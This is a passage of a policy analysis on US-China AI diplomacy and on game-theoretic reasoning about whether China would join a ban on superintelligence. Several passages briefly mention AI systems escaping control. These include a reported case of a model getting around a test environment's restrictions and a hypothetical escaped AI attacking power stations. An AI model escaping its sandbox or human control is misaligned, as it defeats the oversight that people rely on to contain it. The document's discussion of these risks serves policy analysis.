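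Chen also complained that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A ban like the one MIRI proposes would stop American companies from training stronger successors, but it would not remove these two models.

### Expecting powerful AI but not superintelligence

A ban makes most sense to people who think superintelligence is possible and fairly near. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, but not in superintelligence. Some of them are nonetheless pursuing recursive self-improvement, the method by which Amodei fears superintelligence could arrive. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

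Yang's essay expresses a more official kind of doubt. He argues that AI is, in Marxist terms, a new tool of production, rather than mysterious "digital life" or an all-powerful black box, and that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement. Most Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). If so, they would see a ban's computing limits as a large sacrifice for protection against something they expect to manage anyway.

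A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy might also find a ban easier to sign, because it gives up nothing by promising not to build it and could trade the promise for something useful, such as chips. But it would resist the inspections and limits on training that make the promise worth having, and it might neglect enforcement later. China would be a more reliable partner if it believed in the danger.

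Not everyone shares these doubts, and they could fade quickly. Five months after Yang's essay, Qing Yuan, also writing for a Party theory magazine, treated an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility. The Hugging Face attack, which took place between the two essays, may have changed some minds. Or the Party's editors may tolerate a range of opinion on a question its leaders have not settled.

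### China's own proposals

China has proposed its own terms for governing AI. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Beijing released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference. In it, Beijing invited countries to build digital infrastructure, spread AI through industry, share data, agree on standards, and assess risks together. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which was established in Shanghai a year later.

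Neither WAICO nor the support for AI abroad that Xi announced in July involves asking anyone to stop developing AI. Chen Zhimin (2026) explains in the *People's Daily* article *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* that WAICO will bring development strategies, rules, technical standards, joint research and help for poorer countries into one permanent framework, based on the principle that all countries, large or small, have an equal right to develop and use AI. In July, Xi offered 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and a weather warning system for 30 of those countries.

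A ban would take part of that right away from everyone. China has promised poorer countries that AI will help them catch up, and Qing Yuan complains that a few rich countries hold 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. Beijing would have to explain to its partners why the most advanced research should stop while AI was so unequally distributed. MIRI's two-member council would also be awkward for China, because Chinese officials regularly condemn small clubs that make rules for others. They might overcome that objection if China held one of the two vetoes.

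Xue Lan (2026) wrote in October, in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇*, that global AI governance had moved during the year from forming a consensus to building institutions. If so, the institution China chose to build is good evidence of its priorities. American chip controls could explain why Beijing wanted its own body, but they cannot easily explain why it gave that body so little to do about runaway AI.

### Where the specialists disagree

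ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written the day after Xi's speech, concludes that he has raised technical AI safety to the highest policy agenda. It also cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. A state willing to make its own companies lose foreign customers could probably also force them to obey a ban. But limits on overseas access would still let the companies train better models.

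Singer and colleagues were more cautious a year earlier. They suggested judging the safety experts' influence by whether top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. By the end of 2026 the leaders had clearly engaged, but the commitments are weaker. Guidelines from May 2026 ask developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and to leave final decisions to users. They do not limit how capable an agent may become.

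In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Chan finds it hard to call the competition between the United States and China a race because their goals for AI differ so much. On his account, China might give up less than Americans assume by promising not to build superintelligence, though it would still lose a lot from limits on ordinary models.

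The Chinese writer Fang Shimin, a longtime critic of official science, is the most pessimistic. In *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑* (2026), whose title compares the AI boom to Mao's disastrous Great Leap Forward, he claims that China could not even allow an American-style debate about slowing AI down. He sees enthusiasm at every level of society, driven partly by money and partly by a patriotic wish to overtake the United States. He overstates the censorship, since the *Qiushi* article discusses human extinction in the Party's own journal. He may still be right that nobody could campaign for a halt, because the official warnings do not call for one.

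Wong is more hopeful because he thinks both countries have a strong interest in preventing extinction. He suggests that the two governments develop joint measures of how dangerous models are, cooperate against malicious users, and expand academic exchange, but he does not ask them to stop developing superintelligence.

These writers mostly agree that some Chinese concern is real, but they disagree about how much it matters compared with growth and political control. ChinaTalk has the better case on how much attention China's leaders pay to AI's risks, given what Xi and *Qiushi* have published since 2025. Singer and colleagues' cautious view has held up better on whether China is willing to make sacrifices to reduce those risks.

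### Telling an obstacle from an excuse

American policy can matter a great deal without being the main reason for a Chinese refusal. The chance that China joins a ban depends on two other probabilities:

chance of joining = chance that China would want a ban from a partner it trusted × chance that it trusts Washington, if it wants one

As an illustration, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that China wants a ban and a 10 per cent chance that, if it does, it trusts Washington enough to join. The chance of China joining would then be 2 per cent. If Washington earned China's complete trust, the chance would rise to 20 per cent, so China would still probably refuse. This calculation treats China's wish for a ban as fixed, but chip controls may reduce it by making Beijing more determined to build its own AI.

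Several observations would help to show which probability is the lower one.

| What to watch | If American policy is the obstacle | If it is the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's reply to an offer of a ban | It names its terms and keeps to them | It finds new objections when Washington meets the old ones |
| A relaxation of chip controls | Officials start to discuss limits on training | They take the chips and discuss nothing new |
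| The same proposal from a third country | Beijing is noticeably warmer | It is just as cool |
| Rules for Chinese laboratories | Regulators learn to monitor large training runs | They regulate only products and their users |
| WAICO's agenda | China proposes limits that depend on American participation | It keeps to standards, training and development |

Some of this evidence already exists. Washington allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, and Xi offered no limits on AI development seven months later. But this was a poor test, because Trump had asked for a share of the revenue rather than limits, and few of the chips arrived. Washington then tightened the controls with the November rule on rented chips. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website repeated its warning about human survival, which suggests that Chinese concern about AI does not simply rise and fall with American chip policy.

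WAICO's agenda is more revealing, because China can influence it without waiting for Washington. If China wanted a ban but distrusted the United States, it would not bind itself alone, but it could offer to stop if the Americans also stopped and accepted inspection. Xi's speech and Qing Yuan's article contain no such offer. Beijing may be saving one for negotiations, or may see no point in making it to a president who called the danger a hoax. A bare offer would not prove much, since China could make it expecting Trump to refuse, but an offer with detailed terms for inspecting China's own data centres would be much harder to explain as a pretext.

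## What have the two governments agreed on while the chip controls stayed in force?

China has not offered terms for a ban, but since 2024 it has reached several smaller agreements on AI with the United States, all while the chip controls were in force. The two governments' published accounts of their meetings often differ.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Exchange of views on AI risk; concern about China's misuse of AI | Exchange of views; protest against American restrictions |
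| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Nothing about AI in the fact sheet | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | "SI Dialogue", to meet by November; channel for SI incidents | "AI Dialogue", to meet in November; channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military operations, according to Bessent | Xi's call for coordination on AI safety; nothing on military AI |

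### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Fudan University traces the official talks to November 2023, when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. Their officials held the first session in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, they agreed that AI brought great opportunities and serious risks, but produced no joint statement, specific project or new rules. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both sides wanted to continue, but two years passed before the next session.

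The chip controls may have partly contributed to that gap. If Carnegie is right that the Chinese delegation came to get the controls lifted, Beijing had little reason to return once Washington had refused. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that each delegation should pair senior officials with genuine technical experts, which they think the Geneva talks lacked. The change of president in January 2025 would probably have interrupted the talks anyway.

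Biden and Xi still reached one specific agreement: in Lima, six months after the Geneva talks, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, along with a looser promise to develop military AI prudently. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* links the agreement to the Geneva talks, which suggests that even an unproductive meeting can help produce a later agreement.

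The nuclear commitment covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the systems that inform that decision, so an AI that mistook a satellite launch for an attack could still mislead the people in charge. Neither government promised inspections or gave up anything it wanted. The United States had already adopted the same rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and China's leaders have always kept their nuclear weapons under tight central control. Neither side withdrew the commitment when Washington tightened the chip controls 16 days later and Beijing banned mineral exports in reply.

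### Beijing, May 2026

Four days after Trump left Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo said the two countries needed to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI". He evidently saw the talks as a way to help AI development rather than restrain it.

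The White House had published its own list of results on 17 May, which includes aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but not AI. Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, so the omission does not mean that Washington disputed the agreement. The fact sheet advertised benefits to workers and farmers, and AI risk did not fit that purpose well. The White House may also have preferred not to publicise talks that its supporters could mistake for regulation. Whatever the reason, Beijing was the government that put the talks on the official record, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China avoids the subject.

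### Conditions for the September talks

Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as China's conditions for the next round. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes two principles from it. The first was that the two sides should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was that if the United States wanted to talk about rules, it must first prove that they were equally effective against its own companies, for instance through investigations and outside audits.

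The post also raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is closer to an offer of mutual limits than anything in Xi's July speech. But a broadcaster's post doesn't commit anyone to anything, and China could regulate a few dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks, while still letting its companies train ever larger models.

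The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition. It says the Trump administration has built a secret licensing system for frontier models, in practice if not in law. Officials used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, but exempted Chinese open models. Chinese models therefore face fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do. But CCTV wanted Washington to publish its rules, and Beijing can't give it credit for rules that are secret.

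Before the talks began, Bessent, who was to lead the American delegation, ruled out a pause. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress urged the delegation to ask the Chinese directly whether they were open to pacing. Neither government has publicly mentioned asking or answering that question. If Bessent didn't ask it, he didn't test his claim that the Chinese won't pause.

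### The dialogue and the incident channel

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not include chip export controls. That looks like a change from Geneva, since the Chinese discussed AI risk without first getting a concession on chips.

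Chinese officials may still have raised their complaint about the chip controls under another agenda item. A commerce ministry spokesperson called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In the same round, the negotiators discussed tariffs, the trade truce and new councils for trade and investment. Holding the AI talks within trade consultations makes it easier to exchange a safety promise for a commercial concession, but it also puts trade officials in charge of a technical subject.

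Bessent told CNBC that he wanted protocols for the main dangers, including runaway AI agents and hackers who work for no government. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, and said the laboratories could choose to slow their research at any time, although he had said two weeks earlier that the country could not pause.

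Beijing accepted the alert system within a week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which is almost the same as China's but uses "SI" in place of "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. Despite its name, the SI Dialogue is therefore about AI in general, and neither text commits the two governments to discussing superintelligence.

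They also do not define an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what would be serious enough to report or what the notice would have to contain. Nothing published in September settles whether China would have to tell Washington if a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment again, this time in Beijing. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

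Such a channel could still be useful. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese power stations, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether the US government had ordered the attack. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party fears a reckless American laboratory more than it fears its own companies. If so, China gains more from receiving warnings than it loses by promising to send them.

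### Did the dialogue meet in November?

China seemed to want a substantial session. On 2 October the state-linked social media account Yuyuan Tantian reported that the Chinese negotiators had run out of time in September and wanted to deal with specifics in November. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US-China AI dialogue in November discuss?"), the account listed three topics:

- shared grades of AI risk, including which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control;
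- rules for the incident channel, covering what to report, how soon, and what happens if a government fails to report;
- a wider discussion in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

The first two would help prepare for a ban. Governments cannot forbid superintelligence until they agree on what is dangerous about it, and penalties for failing to report an incident would be the first real obligation in any of these agreements.

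Bessent's list was milder. In a speech on 10 November, he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

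It is doubtful that the session took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as due. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later does not mention it, and Bessent, who had good reason to publicise a success, emphasised a different result when he got home. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's commentary in the Chinese magazine *Caixin*, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), still referred to the dialogue only as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a date, a list of participants or a result since. Officials may have met privately on the sidelines of the summit, or the session may have been postponed because of the dispute over rented chips. Without an account from either government, there is too little evidence to count the session as an achievement.

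### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, three days after Washington issued its rule on rented chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control". The only joint result it reports is a decision to draft an action plan for the overall relationship.

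American accounts contain more. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails. It adds that they talked about superintelligence with great interest but did not define it, so they may have meant AI of any kind. Neither outlet identifies a specific rule, and on the same day Trump told the APEC summit that he opposed regulation that would stifle AI. He seems to like the idea of guardrails that he and Xi control personally, but there is no sign that they agreed on any.

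Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC the day after the meeting that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne reports. The first rule would require a person to approve every shot by an automatic air-defence gun, but the second would allow an AI to choose and attack targets on its own once a general had ordered the operation.

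Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement, and the only source for one is an American official, Bessent. In 2024 both governments published the nuclear commitment, so each could hold the other to it. Bessent may well have fairly summarised something Xi said, since Xi regularly talks about human control of AI. But a future Chinese government could deny that China ever promised anything.

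### What the agreements can prove

Chip controls do not prevent all cooperation. Washington tightened or clarified them within about a month of four of the leaders' meetings: before San Francisco in 2023, after Lima in 2024, after Beijing in May 2026 and before Shenzhen. China protested, sometimes retaliated, and kept talking. On 28 September 2026 it called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China would not have behaved this way if it were using the controls as a pretext to avoid every agreement on AI.

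A ban is harder to agree on because both countries would have to give up much more. The agreements reached so far apply equally to both, and none requires a company to train a smaller model or delay one. Neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and both want a warning if the other's AI escapes. China could agree to all this even if it believed the United States wanted to contain it, because none of these promises would help the United States do that.

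For the same reason, China has learned little about American motives. Suppose a US government worried about safety would certainly propose an incident channel, and one that cared only about its lead in AI would do so nine times out of ten. A Chinese official who had put the chance of a safety motive at 20 per cent should then raise it to only about 22 per cent after the proposal. American officials have learned equally little about China, because its agreement to a hotline is weak evidence that it would admit inspectors to its data centres.

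The talks have also revealed a practical weakness unrelated to trust. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has institutions that combine the ability to test models with authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy and diplomatic coordination. The two governments have yet to say who will answer the incident hotline, so they are a long way from running the mutual inspections in MIRI's draft.

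### Stepping stones or substitutes

Supporters of small steps think they lead to larger ones. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group said the two sides may want to start with something relatively easy because early results can "build more mutual trust". He was talking about farm trade, which he contrasted with AI and chips, but people often make the same argument about AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

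The Center for American Progress wants the talks to lead to pacing, and does not think the two countries must trust each other first. On its account, each needs only to understand how much it would lose if AI escaped control. Before the September talks it proposed five results, which make a useful yardstick:

| Proposed result | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed, but without published rules |
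| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing | None announced |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general dialogue with a date, but no mandate on pacing |
| A joint declaration that both will publish research on keeping AI under control | None announced |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control and pacing | None; each government published its own list |

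The two governments adopted the least demanding proposal and half of another. The incident channel resembles an early step on MIRI's hypothetical path to a ban, but neither government has promised to take any of the later steps, such as giving advance notice of large training runs.

Abiri calls the channel a good first step but says it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. This would be the first rule to impose costs on companies in both countries. But it would regulate only the release of models, not their training, and a system capable of escaping might do so before anyone decided to release it.

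MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a modest exchange of technical practice rather than anything like arms control. The talks would cover only shared problems such as cyberattacks, misuse of AI to make weapons, and unreliable systems. They would exclude export controls, open models and Chinese access to American models. Talks this limited could survive a trade war, but a ban would have to deal with chips and open models, which the two governments would already have excluded.

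Chen, a Chinese commentator quoted in Asia Times, expresses the doubt more harshly. He thinks Washington wanted "maximum political gain at minimum cost" from the talks, and he predicted that its containment strategy would become more obvious after the November elections. The rule on rented chips appeared within two weeks of the vote, so Chinese readers could reasonably feel that he was right. But Trump also continued the dialogue after the election, when he had less to gain from it.

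Small agreements can replace a large one without anyone planning it. They give both presidents something to announce and let officials assure worried voters that the governments are dealing with the problem. If the incident channel worked well, it might make rapid development feel safe enough to continue. There is no proof that small agreements have replaced a larger one, because nobody has offered a larger one.

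The record since 2024 only weakly supports the hopeful view that each step makes a harder one possible. The promises have become broader, extending from nuclear weapons to major military operations and AI incidents, but not more demanding. The newest is also the vaguest, and only one side has confirmed it. Talks resumed only in the second half of 2026, so this approach has had little time to work, and it may not get much more if Amodei's September warning about swarms of AI agents is right. Negotiators agreed on a hotline in six days, but more than two months later they have not published its rules.

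Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. AsiaOne expects them to address the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and the future of the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Its report mentions no plans for AI. Bessent says he is approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

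## Does the United States have to move first?

Each government has learned little from the agreements reached so far about whether the other would give up superintelligence. Either could try making a first move, a step towards a ban taken before the other has committed to one. For the United States, this could be as small as a new rule for American laboratories or as large as a complete halt. A small step is much less risky than a halt, whose outcome would depend on China's reaction, but it may not impress Beijing.

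Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what somebody else will choose, helps to show when a first move could work.

### When stopping pays

Imagine that China and the United States each choose between stopping and racing towards superintelligence. The table gives the value of each outcome to China. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | America stops | America races |
|---|---|---|
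| China stops | 4 | 0 |
| China races | 3 | 2 |

China does best if both countries stop, because nobody loses control of AI and neither country dominates the other. It does worst if it stops and the United States builds superintelligence. Racing while the United States stops is worth 3 to China, since it might win but might also lose control of the AI it built.

Let p be the probability, in the eyes of Chinese leaders, that America will stop. Then:

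value of stopping = 4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p

value of racing = 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = p + 2

Stopping is better only when 4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3. Chinese leaders who put p at 1/2 would therefore race, although they would much rather both countries stopped. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do so. An American move that raised p from 1/2 to 3/4 would change China's choice from racing to stopping.

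Racing alone could instead be worth 5 to China, perhaps because its leaders are confident that they could control superintelligence and use it to dominate. The value of racing would then be 3p + 2, which is greater than 4p for every possible p, so China would race even if it were certain that America had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an American halt would give China the outcome it likes best. A first move that works only by building trust can therefore succeed only in an assurance game.

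*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the situation is actually an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. It reasons that a government would race only if it thought superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage, but that such an advantage would also make racing extremely dangerous. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first, an AI able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped, and the few people controlling it could overthrow their own government. In the paper's example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back alone 0. With those values, China should stop if p, the probability that the United States also stops, is above 1/9, so even a very suspicious government would agree.

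Their argument depends on Chinese leaders believing that superintelligence would be both decisive and hard to control. Officials who expect AI to be powerful but governable, as most Chinese policymakers reportedly do, would see more value in racing while America holds back. Even leaders who fear AI might still race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, they will build it. Chinese leaders could reason the same way.

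### When one country is behind

The United States is ahead, which affects what a first move would do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race between a leader and a laggard. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses makes its system safe. They find four possible "worlds":

- Safe Harmony, in which both states pause because they see racing as far too dangerous.
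- Preemption, in which both race because they fear defeat more than catastrophe.
- Trust, in which each will pause if it expects the other to, as in the assurance game.
- Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

American signals of good intent would be most useful in the Trust world, but in the Subversion world an American pause gives China its chance.

Under their formulas, whether both states pause may depend on a small difference in how bad they think uncontrolled superintelligence would be. Suppose the winner gets everything, the technology is fairly predictable, and the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states are equally careful. If both think that uncontrolled superintelligence would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. If they think it would be four times as bad, the laggard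 also pauses, but only because the leader has. The laggard switches from racing to pausing when they think it would be about 3.6 times as bad.

The same formulas suggest that promising to share the benefits of AI could make an American pause more effective. If the loser of a safe race could still expect 30 per cent of the winner's reward, the laggard would follow at a ratio of about 2.2. A believable promise could therefore partly substitute for convincing China that the technology is dangerous.

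The model has two weaknesses. It gives both countries the same estimate of the danger, though Washington and Beijing might disagree about it. Also, one of the two states always ends up with superintelligence, even if both pause, so the model describes pacing better than a ban. A lagging country that pauses is usually accepting second place, which is what Chinese commentators suspected Amodei of offering. Under a ban, neither country would get superintelligence, so China would have less reason to see joint restraint as gradually losing to the United States.

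### What makes a signal believable

To raise p, American officials need to send a costly signal, meaning an action that shows their intent because a state with the opposite intent would lose too much by taking it.

Suppose that Chinese leaders put the chance that America is sincere at 0.4, and that a sincere America will stop while an insincere one will race. Then p is also 0.4, too low for China to stop in the assurance game. America now does something that a sincere government would do with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.2. China's belief becomes:

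(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.73

This is above 2/3, so China stops. If America had only made a statement, which a sincere government would make with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.7, the result would have been:

(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 0.43

China would still race. A sincere government is equally likely to choose either signal, so the two differ only in how often an insincere government would copy them.

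If Chinese leaders were waiting for the United States to make a sacrifice and it never did, their belief would fall from 0.4 to about 0.14. American officials who think inaction keeps their options open may be confirming Beijing's suspicions.

Nobody knows how likely a sincere or an insincere America would be to make a given concession, and a Chinese official who regards every American move as containment will see little difference between the two likelihoods. That suspicion would be reasonable if the stakes were high enough, since an insincere America might gladly halt training for a few months if that persuaded China to dismantle its largest data centres. To be a credible signal, a concession has to require the United States to give up more than it could gain by deceiving China.

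Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that Washington share its research on AI safety, much as it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, and that sharing would show a wish to avoid a race. But if the first claim is true, even a government seeking dominance might share the research to help keep Chinese AI under control, so Beijing would learn little about American motives.

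If American laboratories showed Chinese scientists that they could not control their own strongest systems, leaders in Beijing might reduce the value they put on racing alone from 5 to 3. That would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. An American halt could have the same effect, because the country with the best models would be unlikely to give up its lead unless its experts had seen something alarming. A concession unrelated to AI, such as a tariff cut, might improve trust but would not change Chinese estimates of the danger from AI.

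### Osgood's small steps

An act big enough to convince Beijing might be too risky for any American president. During the Cold War, the American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a gradual approach, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), about his talk to a student peace group at Harvard, defines a unilateral initiative as an activity that is peaceful in itself and "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". For example, the United States might withdraw from some foreign bases, or make its early-warning system work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first.

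One side begins with a small conciliatory step and invites the other to reply. If the reply is comparable, the first side takes a larger step, and so on. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar, writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If no reply comes, the United States can reverse the steps without losing much.

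Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes six rules from Osgood's 1962 book on the scheme. In plainer words, they are:

- Adjust the risk of each step to how much the opponent has reciprocated.
- Vary the steps by place and by field, from science and culture to trade and disarmament.
- Do not let the opponent predict the next step before you announce it.
- Be sincere, because allies and enemies will soon notice if you are not.
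- Announce each step publicly in advance, as part of a deliberate policy, and invite a reply.
- Keep going for a considerable time, even without an immediate reply and even if tension rises elsewhere.

Osgood thought this "more like courtship than marriage", since each side moves separately while watching the other.

A reversible step requires little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of sincerity, but the evidence from several steps can add up. Assume a sincere America would take each step with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.5. One step raises China's belief that America is sincere from 0.4 to 0.52, a second to 0.63 and a third to 0.73, the same level as after the single act that requires a large sacrifice.

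That calculation only works if each step is an independent test. A government that agreed to one scientific exchange for show would probably agree to two more, and Chinese officials would learn almost nothing from the additional exchanges. Osgood's rule about variety helps because steps in different fields burden different ministries and industries. His rule about persistence also helps because an insincere government is likely to tire of making concessions that bring it nothing.

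Washington would find it hard to persist. If one department took a hostile measure after three successful steps, and that measure was twice as likely from an insincere government as from a sincere one, China's belief that the United States was sincere would fall back to 0.58 and China would race. The Commerce Department's rule on rented chips, issued three days before the Shenzhen summit, shows how easily this could happen. A president who wanted to follow Osgood would need to control the whole government's China policy, including the parts unrelated to AI.

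*Unilateral Initiatives*, by the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, begins with a passage by Mulford Sibley, who pointed out that the arms race was itself a series of unilateral steps. Sibley asked whether unilateral steps towards peace could be as effective as those towards war had been. In the game above, steps towards peace are at a disadvantage because China races whenever p is below 2/3, so even a modest suspicion is enough to make it race.

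### Pressure instead of reassurance

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so to get a mutual one, the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade. They are writing about pacing, but Washington could use the same threat to seek a ban.

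Reassurance is meant to raise p, while a threat makes racing less attractive. If American penalties reduce China's payoff by 1 whenever it races, the payoff from racing alone falls to 2 and the payoff from racing together falls to 1. Stopping is now better when 4p is greater than p + 1, so the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/3. Chinese leaders who put p at 0.4 would now stop, even if their view of American intentions had not improved.

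Pressure can also work where reassurance is useless. When racing alone is worth 5, no amount of trust makes China stop. A penalty of 1.5 reduces that value to 3.5, and China would then stop if p were above 1/2. People who believe Beijing simply wants to win have a better reason to favour pressure than people who think it only fears being cheated.

But Chinese leaders would treat the threat as evidence about American motives. If it cut their belief that America is sincere from 0.4 to 0.3, they would be below the new threshold of 1/3 and would race after all. Their belief would fall that far if an America seeking dominance were only about one and a half times as likely to make the threat as a sincere America.

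In theory, a harsher penalty could solve this. If the penalty for racing were 2, China would be better off stopping at any p above zero. But China would have to believe that Washington would impose it, even though a trade war would hurt Americans too. In 2025 China tightened its controls on rare earths, and both governments then suspended some of their measures. Chinese leaders could reasonably expect another threat to end the same way.

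They would also have to believe that the penalty would end if they stopped. If China loses 1 whether it stops or races, the penalty doesn't affect the choice, and the threshold goes back to 2/3. The existing chip controls have roughly this defect. They hurt China, but Washington has not publicly offered to lift them in return for limits on Chinese AI, so they give Beijing no reason to accept such limits.

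Salib and Goldstein are probably right that China would resist permanent second place, but the terms are part of the problem. If such a deal made joint restraint worth only 3 to China, no level of trust would persuade it to stop. A penalty of 1 would lower the trust threshold to 1/2. Better terms that restored the value to 4 would lower it to 2/3, and combining them with the penalty would lower it to 1/3. If China accepted a deal only under threat, it would also have a reason to cheat as soon as the threat weakened.

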